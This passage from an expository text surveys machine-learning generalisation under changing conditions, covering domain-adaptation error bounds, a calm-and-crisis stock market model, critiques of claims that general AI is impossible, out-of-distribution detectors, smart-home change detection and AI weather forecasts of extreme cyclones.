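The last term, β, is the lowest sum of training error and target error that any single rule could achieve. If the best available rule is wrong on 1 percent of training cases and 2 percent of target cases, β is 0.03. A program with a training error of 0.04 would then have an error of at most 0.04 + 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.27 on the target. The actual error may be much lower.

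The two added terms correspond fairly well to unfamiliar cases (*d*) and changed rules (β). *A survey on domain adaptation theory (2020)* explains that a useful bound needs one term for the difference between the inputs and another for the difference between the correct answers. According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation (2021)*, β is zero if the correct answers follow the same rule in both places and the program could have learned that rule. An extreme storm can therefore raise *d* while β stays at zero.

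The game with six counters shows the opposite case. Suppose a program learns the table of wins and losses for the old goal, and then someone reverses the goal. If each number of counters is equally common before and after, the inputs haven't changed and *d* is 0. But the correct answers differ for one, four and five counters. Any fixed table must get each of those three wrong under one goal or the other, so β is 3/6, or 0.5. The old table had no errors under the old goal, so the bound on its error under the new one is 0.5, and it does get half the positions wrong.

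The bound is much less informative in the red pixel example. The two rules always agree on images with a red pixel and always disagree on images with a yellow one. If all later images have a yellow pixel, ½*d* is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100 percent. The rule that flips its answers does get every image wrong, but the rule that ignores the pixel makes no errors. Aaronson and colleagues think the condition for a useful bound almost never holds in the cases that matter in practice.

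Engineers can estimate *d* without knowing the correct answers. *Transferability in Deep Learning (2022)* describes the usual method, which is to train a second program to tell training inputs from target inputs. If the program is right 60 percent of the time on equal numbers of each, the estimate of ½*d* is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. This method requires inputs from the target, so it can't give a warning before the change. Estimating β also requires correct answers from the target, so an alarm that monitors only the inputs can't do it.

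### Calm and crisis in ten stock markets

Past data can mislead even when they include every kind of condition that will occur later, because the mix may change. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models a stock market that switches between a calm state and a crisis state, using these symbols:

- *π* is the share of crisis days in the training data.
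- *p*₀₁ is the probability that a crisis day follows a calm one.
- *R*₀ and *R*₁ are a program's error rates on calm days and on crisis days.

With the training mix of days, the program's error is *R*mix = (1 − *π*)*R*₀ + *πR*₁. If today is calm, its expected error tomorrow is *R*future = (1 − *p*₀₁)*R*₀ + *p*₀₁*R*₁. Subtracting one from the other gives

*R*future − *R*mix = (*p*₀₁ − *π*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀).

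Over a longer period, the actual share of crisis days, *π*future, replaces *p*₀₁. Suppose a program is wrong on 45 percent of calm days and 55 percent of crisis days. If crisis days were 10 percent of its training data but are 40 percent of the days when people use it, its error rate rises by 0.3 × 0.1, or three percentage points. The error rate stays the same if the mix of days does not change or if the program is equally accurate in both states.

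Poudel turns this into a penalty, |*π*future − *π*| × ½*d*, where *d* is Ben-David and colleagues' divergence between calm and crisis days. The test used ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. Five types of program learned from eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then made predictions for the following two years. The study covers 84 such periods. It measures wrong predictions of direction, not money lost.

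When the penalty used the actual share of crisis days in the two later years, its rank correlation with the size of the error gap was 0.729, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.635 to 0.801. When the penalty used only training data, with *p*₀₁ in place of *π*future, the correlation was 0.084, and the interval of −0.097 to 0.272 included zero. The difficulty was estimating how many crisis days were coming, since the two kinds of day were easy to tell apart. On average, ½*d* was 0.93, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 96.5 percent.

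Both correlations need some caution, and the study is a preprint by a single author. The high correlation follows partly from how the quantities are defined. Poudel calculates *R*mix from error rates in the later period, so the gap always equals (*π*future − *π*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀), and the penalty also contains the factor (*π*future − *π*). The low correlation may partly reflect a poor estimator, because *p*₀₁ is the chance of switching from one day to the next, while *π*future is a share of two years. If calm turned to crisis with probability 0.01 a day and crisis turned to calm with probability 0.03, a quarter of all days would be crisis days in the long run, although *p*₀₁ is only 0.01. A better estimator might have correlated more strongly, but Poudel doesn't test one.

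The same paper also gives a proof that does not depend on the market data. It compares two worlds with identical calm days, in which crises bring a new kind of case. The right answer to the new cases is "up" in one world and "down" in the other. Training only on calm days gives a program no way to distinguish the two worlds, so in at least one of them its expected error rate on the new cases is 50 percent or more. If new cases make up 10 percent of future cases, its expected overall error rate in that world is at least five percentage points higher than necessary, however many calm days it trained on.

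### The claim that machines can never overcome the limit

Some writers conclude that machines face a barrier of principle. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of their 2022 book that artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches the general intelligence of human beings, is mathematically impossible. Their argument has roughly five steps:

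1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Without an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce its behaviour.
2. People and their surroundings are complex systems, which evolve, respond to context and have no stable set of possible states.
3. Complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along a single history need not match the average over all possible histories.
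4. Learning from data is reliable only if the training data and later data come from one fixed distribution, and non-ergodic systems don't provide one.
5. Low error on past data therefore gives no guarantee about later performance, and no machine can acquire general intelligence.

The physicist Ole Peters devised a gamble that illustrates non-ergodicity. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so wealth averaged over all possible players grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses 10 percent every two rounds, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over 100 rounds, a starting dollar becomes about 131 dollars on average, while the typical player is left with about half a cent.

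This is a good warning against relying on averages, but it doesn't support step 4. The odds in the gamble never change, so a program could learn the two factors and their probabilities from past rounds, then correctly predict the odds of the next round and what will happen to the typical player. Landgrebe and Smith say that the simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems unlearnable. Ergodicity also doesn't keep conditions the same. Poudel's model is ergodic as long as both kinds of switch can occur, yet two years may contain far more crisis days than the eight years before them.

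Step 1 also has a gap, because a program can perform a task without reproducing the system that normally performs it. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess without a model of a grandmaster's brain. One objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that brains obey physical laws, so a computer could in principle simulate one. They reply that nobody could measure the starting state of a brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. This seems a fair reply to a plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but it doesn't rule out other ways of getting the same competence.

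Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger argument about neural networks. Defenders sometimes point out that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, but Landgrebe and Smith answer that this doesn't show that training will find the right function, or that a fixed function exists at all. Ebtekar and colleagues largely agree, noting that simple histograms have an equivalent ability to approximate functions and nobody takes that as a reason to expect them to generalise well.

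Step 5 makes the largest leap by inferring certain failure from the lack of a guarantee. The classic theorem gives no guarantee for a cat classifier that ignores the red pixel, yet the classifier works. Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence that AI systems do well on tests. They cite, for example, OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a popular programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. But they concede that faulty tests don't show that an ability is absent.

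They predict that tests with constantly renewed data will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since chess programs win from positions nobody has reached before. A more careful prediction would be about sequences produced by changed rules, and experiments with agents under hidden rules are relevant to it.

### Preferring rules that use few features

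Step 4 also requires more than is necessary for learning. Aaronson and colleagues prove that a program can apply what it has learned to data from a very different source if it uses only sparse rules, which depend on few of the available features. Suppose there are *n* features, the correct rule uses at most *k* of them, and the program chooses a rule that also uses at most *k* and fits all the training data. Then roughly (*v* + *k* log *n*)/ε examples are enough, where *v* measures the flexibility of rules limited to *k* features.

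The result holds for every new source in which the features that either rule uses have the same joint distribution as before, however much the other features change. Having many irrelevant features to choose from makes little difference. With *k* = 10, going from a thousand features to a million only doubles *k* log *n*, from 69 to 138.

The preference for fewer features settles the emerald puzzle in favor of "green", because the "green" rule depends on whether a stone is an emerald, while the "grue" rule also depends on the date. Goodman's answer to this kind of solution was that people who grew up with "grue" as a basic word would need to mention a date to define "green", and would think "green" the complicated one. Aaronson and colleagues respond that experience arrives already divided into features, such as sights and sounds. They also extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few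 combinations of features, so that the result depends less on how someone lists them. This is plausible for emeralds, but it moves the inductive bias into the description of the world rather than removing it.

They also tested the idea on US census data from 2024. A program learned from data on 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then made the same prediction for 58,797 Texans. Its formula could use up to 711 columns of data. A penalty on large weights set many weights to zero, which removed those columns from the formula, and relaxing the penalty let the program use more columns. The accuracies below give equal weight to the group that earned more than $50,000 and the group that did not.

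| Features used, on average | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of features rises from 102 to 702, the results in California hardly change, while accuracy in Texas falls by more than nine points. Testing on held-out Californians would not have revealed this drop. Still, an engineer who chose the version with the best held-out score would have used about 449 features and lost only about half a point in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration because they did not check whether the two states meet the conditions of their theorem.

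Contrary to Landgrebe and Smith, the theorem shows that learning can succeed even when future data differ from past data, provided that the parts that matter and the correct rule stay the same. If rooks start to move like bishops, preferring rules with few features won't help a program work out how rooks now move. A version of the theorem allows the correct answers to change, but it adds the same β as Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The mathematics doesn't establish how often the relevant parts of the world stay the same, so we have to find that out by observation.

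### What an ideal predictor could infer

Sparsity is one inductive bias among many. Ebtekar and colleagues look for one that no realistic alternative can beat by much, starting from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. This method treats every possible computer program as a predictor. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, raises the weights of programs that predict well, and takes a weighted average of their predictions.

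Success here means low log loss. A predictor that gave probability *p* to what happened loses log₂(1/*p*) bits, so it loses 1 bit if *p* was one half and 10 bits if *p* was 1 in 1,024. If a mixture of predictors gives one of them a starting weight *w*, the mixture assigns any sequence of events at least *w* times the probability that predictor assigns. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/*w*) bits higher than that predictor's. For a starting weight of one in a million, that is about 20 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

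Ebtekar and colleagues extend Solomonoff's method by letting its programs consult all the information the learner already has, such as stored data and the contents of the web. They prove that a rival can outperform this method by at most the amount of information its code contains about the coming data that the learner lacks, plus a fixed constant. They also prove that no short procedure can be expected to create much of this information from nothing.

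The proof doesn't assume that past and future data come from the same source, and it holds even if an opponent chooses the data. But it shows only that no available predictor would have done much better than the ideal predictor, which can still be badly wrong. After a long enough run of zeros, for instance, the ideal predictor gives almost no probability to a one, because no available program can predict when the run will end. Similarly, a European naturalist who had recorded thousands of white swans had little reason to expect a black one.

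Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge serious limits. No computer can run the method exactly, and the evidence that today's neural networks approximate it is preliminary. The theorem also covers only log loss. If predictions are scored by the number of wrong guesses, an opponent can construct a sequence on which the method is wrong every time, while at least one of two simple programs, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, is right at least half the time.

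A loss of twenty bits is trivial over a million forecasts, but a black swan could make the method lose all twenty in one day. This would happen if the market crashed after a rival had given a crash a probability of one half and the method had given it about one in two million. A bank that acted on the method's forecast could be ruined even though the bound held.

### Whether the argument applies to people

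Landgrebe and Smith believe that people escape the limit because the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". But the no-free-lunch theorem is not specific to computers. A person who knows only that *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11 has no more logical basis than a program for expecting *f*(0) to be 0.

Evolution doesn't get around the theorem either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an unlimited population of creatures, each born with one of the possible functions from the number example. Every day brings a new number, and only creatures that answer with the same number survive. Suppose the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, only one in nineteen of the remaining creatures survives day four, which is no better than chance. Natural selection can produce creatures that generalise only if some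 functions were more common than others in the starting population. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that chemistry made them so, because simple mechanisms form more often than complicated ones. Evolution, and then childhood and school, have therefore done a great deal to prepare a person for a strange situation.

Landgrebe and Smith also face a dilemma. If nothing useful carries over from the past to a changed situation, we would expect people to fail there too. If something does carry over and people use it, then a change in the data does not by itself make learning useless, and it is an open question whether a program could use it too.

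They can avoid this difficulty by holding that no mathematics can capture what the brain does, though as materialists they accept that the mind is physical. They add that much practical skill operates below consciousness, where nobody could ever collect training data. Ebtekar and colleagues, by contrast, assume that all physical processes are computable when they apply their theorem to human designers. Neither paper proves its position, and the statistics of changing conditions don't settle their disagreement about whether anyone can model the brain.

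People sometimes cope better than programs, as human Go players do with variations of the ring attack. An ability that no computer could have would explain this, but so would better inductive biases and wider background knowledge, which programs might acquire. People also fail when conditions change, as the lenders who misjudged the subprime market did despite their preparation.

These theorems may not account for part of the human advantage. Their risk bounds apply to a rule that stays fixed after training, but a driver who arrives in Britain keeps learning while driving there.

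## How a system can detect that a case is new

A program has no general awareness that would alert it to a new case, so engineers have it compute a score for how unfamiliar each case is and raise an alarm when the score is too high. Classifiers, which sort cases into a fixed list of classes, are often confident about things unlike anything in their training data, so the obvious measure, the program's own confidence, can miss new cases.

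### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

A neural network that classifies pictures first computes a score *z* for each class. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*).

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and rabbit, and the scores for a picture are 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1, so the probability of "cat" is 403.4/407.1, or about 99 percent. Any picture with these scores gets 99 percent, whether it shows a cat or an airplane. The probabilities must add up to 1 and the list has no entry for "none of these", so 99 percent means only that "cat" fits much better than "dog" or "rabbit". Scores of −94, −99 and −100 would give the same result, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores.

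Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If an airplane shares a few of the cat features, the network will label it a cat with high confidence.

### Confidence and distance

The simplest detector flags a case as new if the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar cases. Li and colleagues tested this method and several similar methods on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On average, the detectors missed more than 60 percent of the new images. Some used the raw scores, which keep information that softmax discards, but this did not solve the problem.

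Low confidence can also be a false alarm. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network divides its probability among several correct labels. Researchers usually measure how well a detector separates new cases from familiar ones by its AUROC, the probability that a random new case gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 when the familiar pictures contained several objects.

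Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the scores. These detectors measure how far a case's features lie from those of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. This fails if the new things have the same features as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the AUROC was 0.537.

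Even when the features contain the difference between new and familiar cases, irrelevant features can obscure it in a distance measure. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the new images, and the best choice for one collection made detection worse on others.

Two preprints illustrate the two failures. In both, researchers trained a second classifier on familiar and new cases together to test whether the network's internal features could distinguish them. In *MOOD* (2026), which covers networks that predict the properties of materials, this classifier did no better than guessing on three of five tasks, so no detector using those features could have worked. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports the opposite problem. Across 19 test settings, the second classifier had an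 AUROC between 0.87 and 1, but no detector fitted only to familiar cases matched it. For one newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier scored 0.88.

### Density models

A density model estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, without using the classes. Flagging the improbable inputs can fail badly, even though it seems the most principled method. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites a 2019 finding that such models can give new images a higher density than the images they were trained on.

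One reason is that the point of highest density need not be typical. If an input consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where every number is 0, about e⁵⁰⁰ times as high as at a typical input. Yet an input close to that point would practically never occur.

A more accurate density model can be a worse detector of new cases. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar numbers follow a bell curve around 0 and new ones a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact model of the familiar numbers flags those far from 0 in either direction, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar numbers far to the left rates larger numbers as less likely and gets about 0.92. It does better only because the new numbers happen to be high, which nobody could learn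 from the familiar ones.

Density is also hard to estimate for detailed inputs. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a test that compares batches of images with a density model and should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time. With batches of 1,000 ordinary handwritten digits, it gave false alarms 17.8 percent of the time at a resolution of 7 by 7 pixels and 82.3 percent at 28 by 28. The test was accurate for images the model generated, but the model did not match the real digits closely enough.

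### Disagreement among networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. If they agree on familiar cases and disagree on new ones, their disagreement can signal that a case is new. A common measure is the entropy of their averaged probabilities, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. If three networks are each certain of a different class, each network's prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average assigns one third to each class, for an entropy of log 3, or about 1.1.

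The trouble is that ordinary ensembles often agree on new cases too, because training removes much of the initial difference between the networks. Wabartha, Durand and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks*, force them to differ. They first train a reference network *g* in the usual way. They then train each member *f* of the ensemble to reduce its error on the training data plus a penalty, λ times its similarity to *g* at a set of "repulsive locations", which are inputs unlike the training data. For numerical predictions, the similarity at such an input *x* is

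exp(−(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / 2σ²).

This is 1 if the two networks give the same answer and close to 0 if their answers are far apart. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and σ sets how different the answers must be. The repulsive inputs can be training examples with added noise or cases from another dataset.

In one experiment, the networks learned to recognize handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the repulsive inputs. When tested on letters, each network alone was almost certain of its answer, with an average entropy of 0.04, but the ensemble's entropy was 1.56. With natural logarithms, that is about as uncertain as an even split among five digits. Accuracy on digits was 98.7 percent, compared with 98.6 for an ordinary ensemble. In another experiment, networks controlled a simulated arm that reached for a red ball. When the ball was blue, an ordinary ensemble was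 more confident than with the red ball, while the new method was less confident.

The experiments by Wabartha and colleagues show less than their paper's title suggests. They chose the repulsive inputs themselves and tuned the method on further unfamiliar data, including a dataset of handwritten letters, before testing it on other letters. They acknowledge that needing three datasets is a limitation. The results show that the method spreads an ensemble's answers for novelties somewhat like those its designers supplied, but not that it would do so for a case nobody had thought of.

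More data doesn't help ensembles detect new cases either. Li and colleagues note that as familiar examples accumulate, fewer networks remain consistent with them and the disagreement between networks shrinks, even though the number of unfamiliar things in the world stays the same.

### Examples of novelty and misleading tests

A designer could add a class called "anything else" and train the system on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network recognized bottles and cans as new because they resemble cups, but it missed hamsters and mice because they are closer to porcupines.

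Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the benefit of such examples carries over to other kinds of novelty. In the usual test, researchers fit a detector to half of a collection of new images and score it on the other half. Lee and Kang also scored detectors on a collection they had not used for fitting. The table gives the AUROC in percent for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

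| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, unseen collection | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to new images | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Fit to 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Fit to all the network's features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that looked nearly perfect in the usual test did worse on unseen image collections than one that had never used a new image. The first detector had mostly learned to recognize particular collections. Lee and Kang found that fitting a single constant on a separate validation collection was harmless.

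A flawed test can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran tested a detector that was supposed to flag office memos as new and got an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the network and the detector had both trained on memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

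A network's accuracy on familiar images is not a reliable guide to how well it will detect new cases. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one type of network, trained in different ways. On average, detection improved as accuracy on familiar images rose, then got worse among the most accurate networks.

### Following surprisal over time

All these detectors test one case or one batch at a time. A lasting change also shows up across many cases, even when each one looks ordinary. Surprisal measures how unexpected an observation is. It equals the model's log loss on that observation, which is log₂(1/*p*) bits if the model assigned it probability *p*.

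Suppose a bedroom motion sensor normally produces 10 percent of a home's sensor readings. Each of its readings has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, any other reading has 0.15, and the average is about 0.47. If the sensor starts to produce half the readings, the average rises to about 1.7 bits, even though no new kind of reading has appeared. A change-point detector tracks the surprisals and estimates the probability that their distribution has shifted and when the shift occurred.

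The method can miss a new case, as Taleb's story of the coin illustrates. Dr. John assumes a fair coin, so every toss has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit, and ninety-nine heads in a row produce the same surprisal as an ordinary mixture of heads and tails. To notice the problem, he would have to track something else, such as the share of heads. Ninety-nine heads are about ten standard deviations above the 49.5 he should expect.

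He could do this without ever having imagined a two-headed coin. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) defines novelty detection similarly, as discovering that the observations rule out every hypothesis on the learner's list. Such a test can show that a hypothesis is missing, but not what it is.

### Eight kinds of change in a smart home

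In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues tested surprisal in the DARPA programme that Senator had announced. The programme defined novelty as a sudden, unannounced and lasting change. Their system, OTACON, works alongside software that infers what a resident is doing, such as cooking or sleeping, from motion, door, light and temperature sensors. Home monitoring for older people relies on such inferences.

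OTACON first builds a probability model of normal sensor data. It then computes the surprisal of each new observation, which measures how improbable the observation is under that model, and passes this value to a change-point detector. If the probability of a change exceeds a threshold, OTACON estimates when the change began and discards the earlier data. It also monitors the activity program's answers and accuracy, and retrains the program on the later data only if accuracy has fallen.

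The researchers used data from four real homes and extended it with realistic synthetic data. Each trial lasted 200 simulated days, with a change at a random point between days 30 and 50. They ran 90 trials for each of eight kinds of change, and OTACON's developers did not learn what the changes were until the evaluation was over. A trial counts as a correct detection if the system raised an alarm after the change and none before it. The delay is the average over those trials.

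| Change | Correct detections | Alarms before the change | Average delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional sensors start working | 17% | 0% | 103.0 |
| The resident's routine jumps ahead by one to ten months | 94% | 3% | 13.5 |
| Data from a different resident appear | 90% | 2% | 6.5 |
| All sensors in one room stop working | 17% | 1% | 95.2 |
| Visitors arrive | 91% | 9% | 0.9 |
| A drop in temperature triggers motion sensors at random | 57% | 11% | 36.5 |
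| The resident pretends to go out | 87% | 0% | 18.7 |
| Daily activities speed up | 22% | 0% | 48.2 |

OTACON detected visitors within a day on average but usually missed changes in which sensors worked. Holder and colleagues explain that the missed changes hardly affected the activity program's accuracy, so there was little reason to react. That is reasonable if accuracy is the only goal, but a family would presumably still want to know that every sensor in a bedroom had failed.

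They also tested two standard methods, after adjusting the settings because the default ones gave alarms almost immediately. The first tracks the program's error rate. For every kind of change, it gave an alarm before the change in at least 76 percent of trials, because the error rate already varied a great deal from day to day. The second checks whether the values of many individual features have shifted. It detected the drop in temperature better than OTACON did, with 90 percent correct detections and fewer early alarms. But for five of the eight changes, it gave an early alarm in more than 60 percent of trials.

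Detection helped the activity program in this test. With visitors in the home, its accuracy after the change averaged about 1.5 times that of a program that never retrained. Retraining also required correct labels for some of the new data, which the test supplied after an alarm but which might not be available in a real home.

### What familiar cases alone can teach

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), extends a 2022 conference paper that set limits on all such detectors. They call detection learnable if, as familiar training data accumulate, a program's error approaches the lowest that any of its available rules could achieve. This must hold for every permitted combination of familiar and new sources. They prove that detection is not learnable if every combination is permitted, essentially because some cases could come from either source.

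Suppose a program observes only the color of a mushroom's cap. Half of the familiar mushrooms have white caps, and so do all the new ones. If new mushrooms make up 10 percent of later finds, flagging every white cap as new misclassifies 45 percent of the finds, while flagging none misclassifies 10 percent. If new mushrooms make up 60 percent, the error rates are 20 percent and 60 percent, respectively. The best rule depends on how common the new mushrooms are, but the training data are the same in both situations.

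Detection can be unlearnable even when no case could come from both the familiar source and the new one. Fang and colleagues prove that standard fully connected networks can then learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that doesn't help, because the rules the network can choose from would have to include nearly every way of dividing the possible images into familiar and new. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of gray.

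These theorems don't rule out useful detectors for particular purposes. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when new images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection works reasonably well in practice and that the earlier theory is too pessimistic. Several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, nonuniform learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary from problem to problem.

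Li and colleagues make a more basic objection. Existing detectors measure whether a network is unsure which label to choose, or whether its features are unusual, and neither is the same as whether a case comes from a different source. They want methods that estimate the probability of that directly. By Bayes' rule, it is

P(new | *x*) = *s* · *q*(*x*) / (*s* · *q*(*x*) + (1 − *s*) · *p*(*x*)),

where *p* is the density of familiar cases, *q* is the density of new ones, and *s* is the share of cases that are new. Familiar data provide information only about *p*. For a true black swan nobody has *q*, so the question that Li and colleagues prefer has no answer without an assumption about what new cases are like. They concede that collecting representative examples is often unrealistic, as in autonomous driving.

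Their critique shows that current detectors make errors that no adjustment will remove, but the detectors can still be useful. Lee and Kang's figures of 89 and 81 percent without any new images are far better than guessing. Training on much larger and more varied data also helps. Even so, Li and colleagues found that the largest network they tested had an error of over 5 percent on a difficult collection, because some new images had the same features as familiar ones.

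Detection may not always be the right goal. A medical program, for example, should usually cope with images from another hospital instead of flagging them. In one experiment, training a network to be uncertain about strange pictures lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10 percent.

### Why most alarms about rare cases are false

When new cases are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose one case in 10,000 is new, and a detector flags 95 percent of new cases and 5 percent of familiar ones. Out of a million cases, 100 are new and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar cases. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2 percent, are correct.

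The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common new cases are. If the novelty scores of new and familiar cases each follow a bell curve of the same width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) therefore recommends using measures based on precision (the share of alarms that are correct) when new cases are rare.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the alarms correct, but the system then misses more new cases. With the same bell curves, making half of the alarms correct means missing nearly 80 percent of the new cases. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet would do worse. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they caught fewer than 40 percent of new images, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

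If a change lasts, a detector can combine evidence from several cases. Suppose it raises an alarm for 95 percent of new cases and 5 percent of familiar ones, so each alarm is 19 times as likely for a new case. Suppose also that the chance that a lasting change has just begun is 1 in 10,000. After one alarm, that chance rises to about 0.2 percent, after three in a row to 41 percent, and after four to 93 percent. This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which is often untrue. For example, an odd but harmless object in front of a camera can set off an alarm in every frame.

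OTACON benefits from evidence that accumulates in this way, but the share of its alarms that are real also depends on how often homes change. Averaged over the eight kinds of change, it gave a false alarm in 3.3 percent of the initial periods, which lasted about 40 days, or roughly one false alarm every three years. It correctly detected 59 percent of the changes. At those rates, about two alarms in three would be real in a home that changed once a year, but only about one in six in a home that changed once a decade. When a black swan is a single event, no later cases arrive in time to confirm the first alarm.

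## Forecasting extremes more severe than any in the training data

A detector can flag a storm as unusual, but people in its path need to know how strong it will become. If the storm is a gray swan, stronger than any in the training data, the model has to extrapolate. Weather is a fair test of whether machine learning can do this, because the laws of physics stay the same and forecasters learn within days whether they were right.

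### How an AI weather model differs from a physical one

A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how pressure, wind, temperature and moisture will change over a short time. It then repeats the calculation from the new state. Simplified formulas represent processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds, but the main equations apply to a storm of any strength. For this reason, the statistician Zhongwei Zhang argues in AlphaGalileo's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that physical models can in theory represent unprecedented situations.

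An AI weather model doesn't contain those equations. FourCastNet, from the chip maker NVIDIA, is a neural network *M* that computes

*x*(*t* + 6 hours) = *M*(*x*(*t*), θ),

where *x* is the state of the whole atmosphere, described by 20 variables, and θ is the network's adjustable numbers. During training, researchers adjust θ until the network's predictions come close to the states that followed in the record. For a five-day forecast, the program applies *M* twenty times, each time to its own last answer.

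Neural networks that forecast weather usually learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. FourCastNet was trained on about 54,000 snapshots from 1979 to 2015, spaced six hours apart. Once trained, such networks run at least 10,000 times faster than physical models, and several have predicted everyday weather up to ten days ahead more accurately than the best physical model. If a network learned from weak storms how pressure, wind and heat affect each other, it might also be able to predict strong ones.

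### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by hiding strong storms from FourCastNet. They prepared five sets of training data:

- all the snapshots;
- only snapshots in which sea-level pressure stayed at or above 988 hectopascals throughout the tropics, which leaves out roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data;
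- a set of the same reduced size that keeps every strong cyclone and leaves out other snapshots at random;
- a set without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific;
- a set without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set, then tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5. They defined Category 5 as a pressure below 970 hectopascals in ERA5 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting states, so each training set produced 255 forecasts per storm.

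Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong cyclones reached Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without them showed Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with the pressure above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecasts began a day before a cyclone crossed 988, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the first day of strengthening fairly well, but their predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near 988, the limit of their training data. When the forecasts began a day after the crossing, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken. Networks trained without a random quarter of the snapshots did about as well as those trained on the full set, so a shortage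 of data did not cause these errors.

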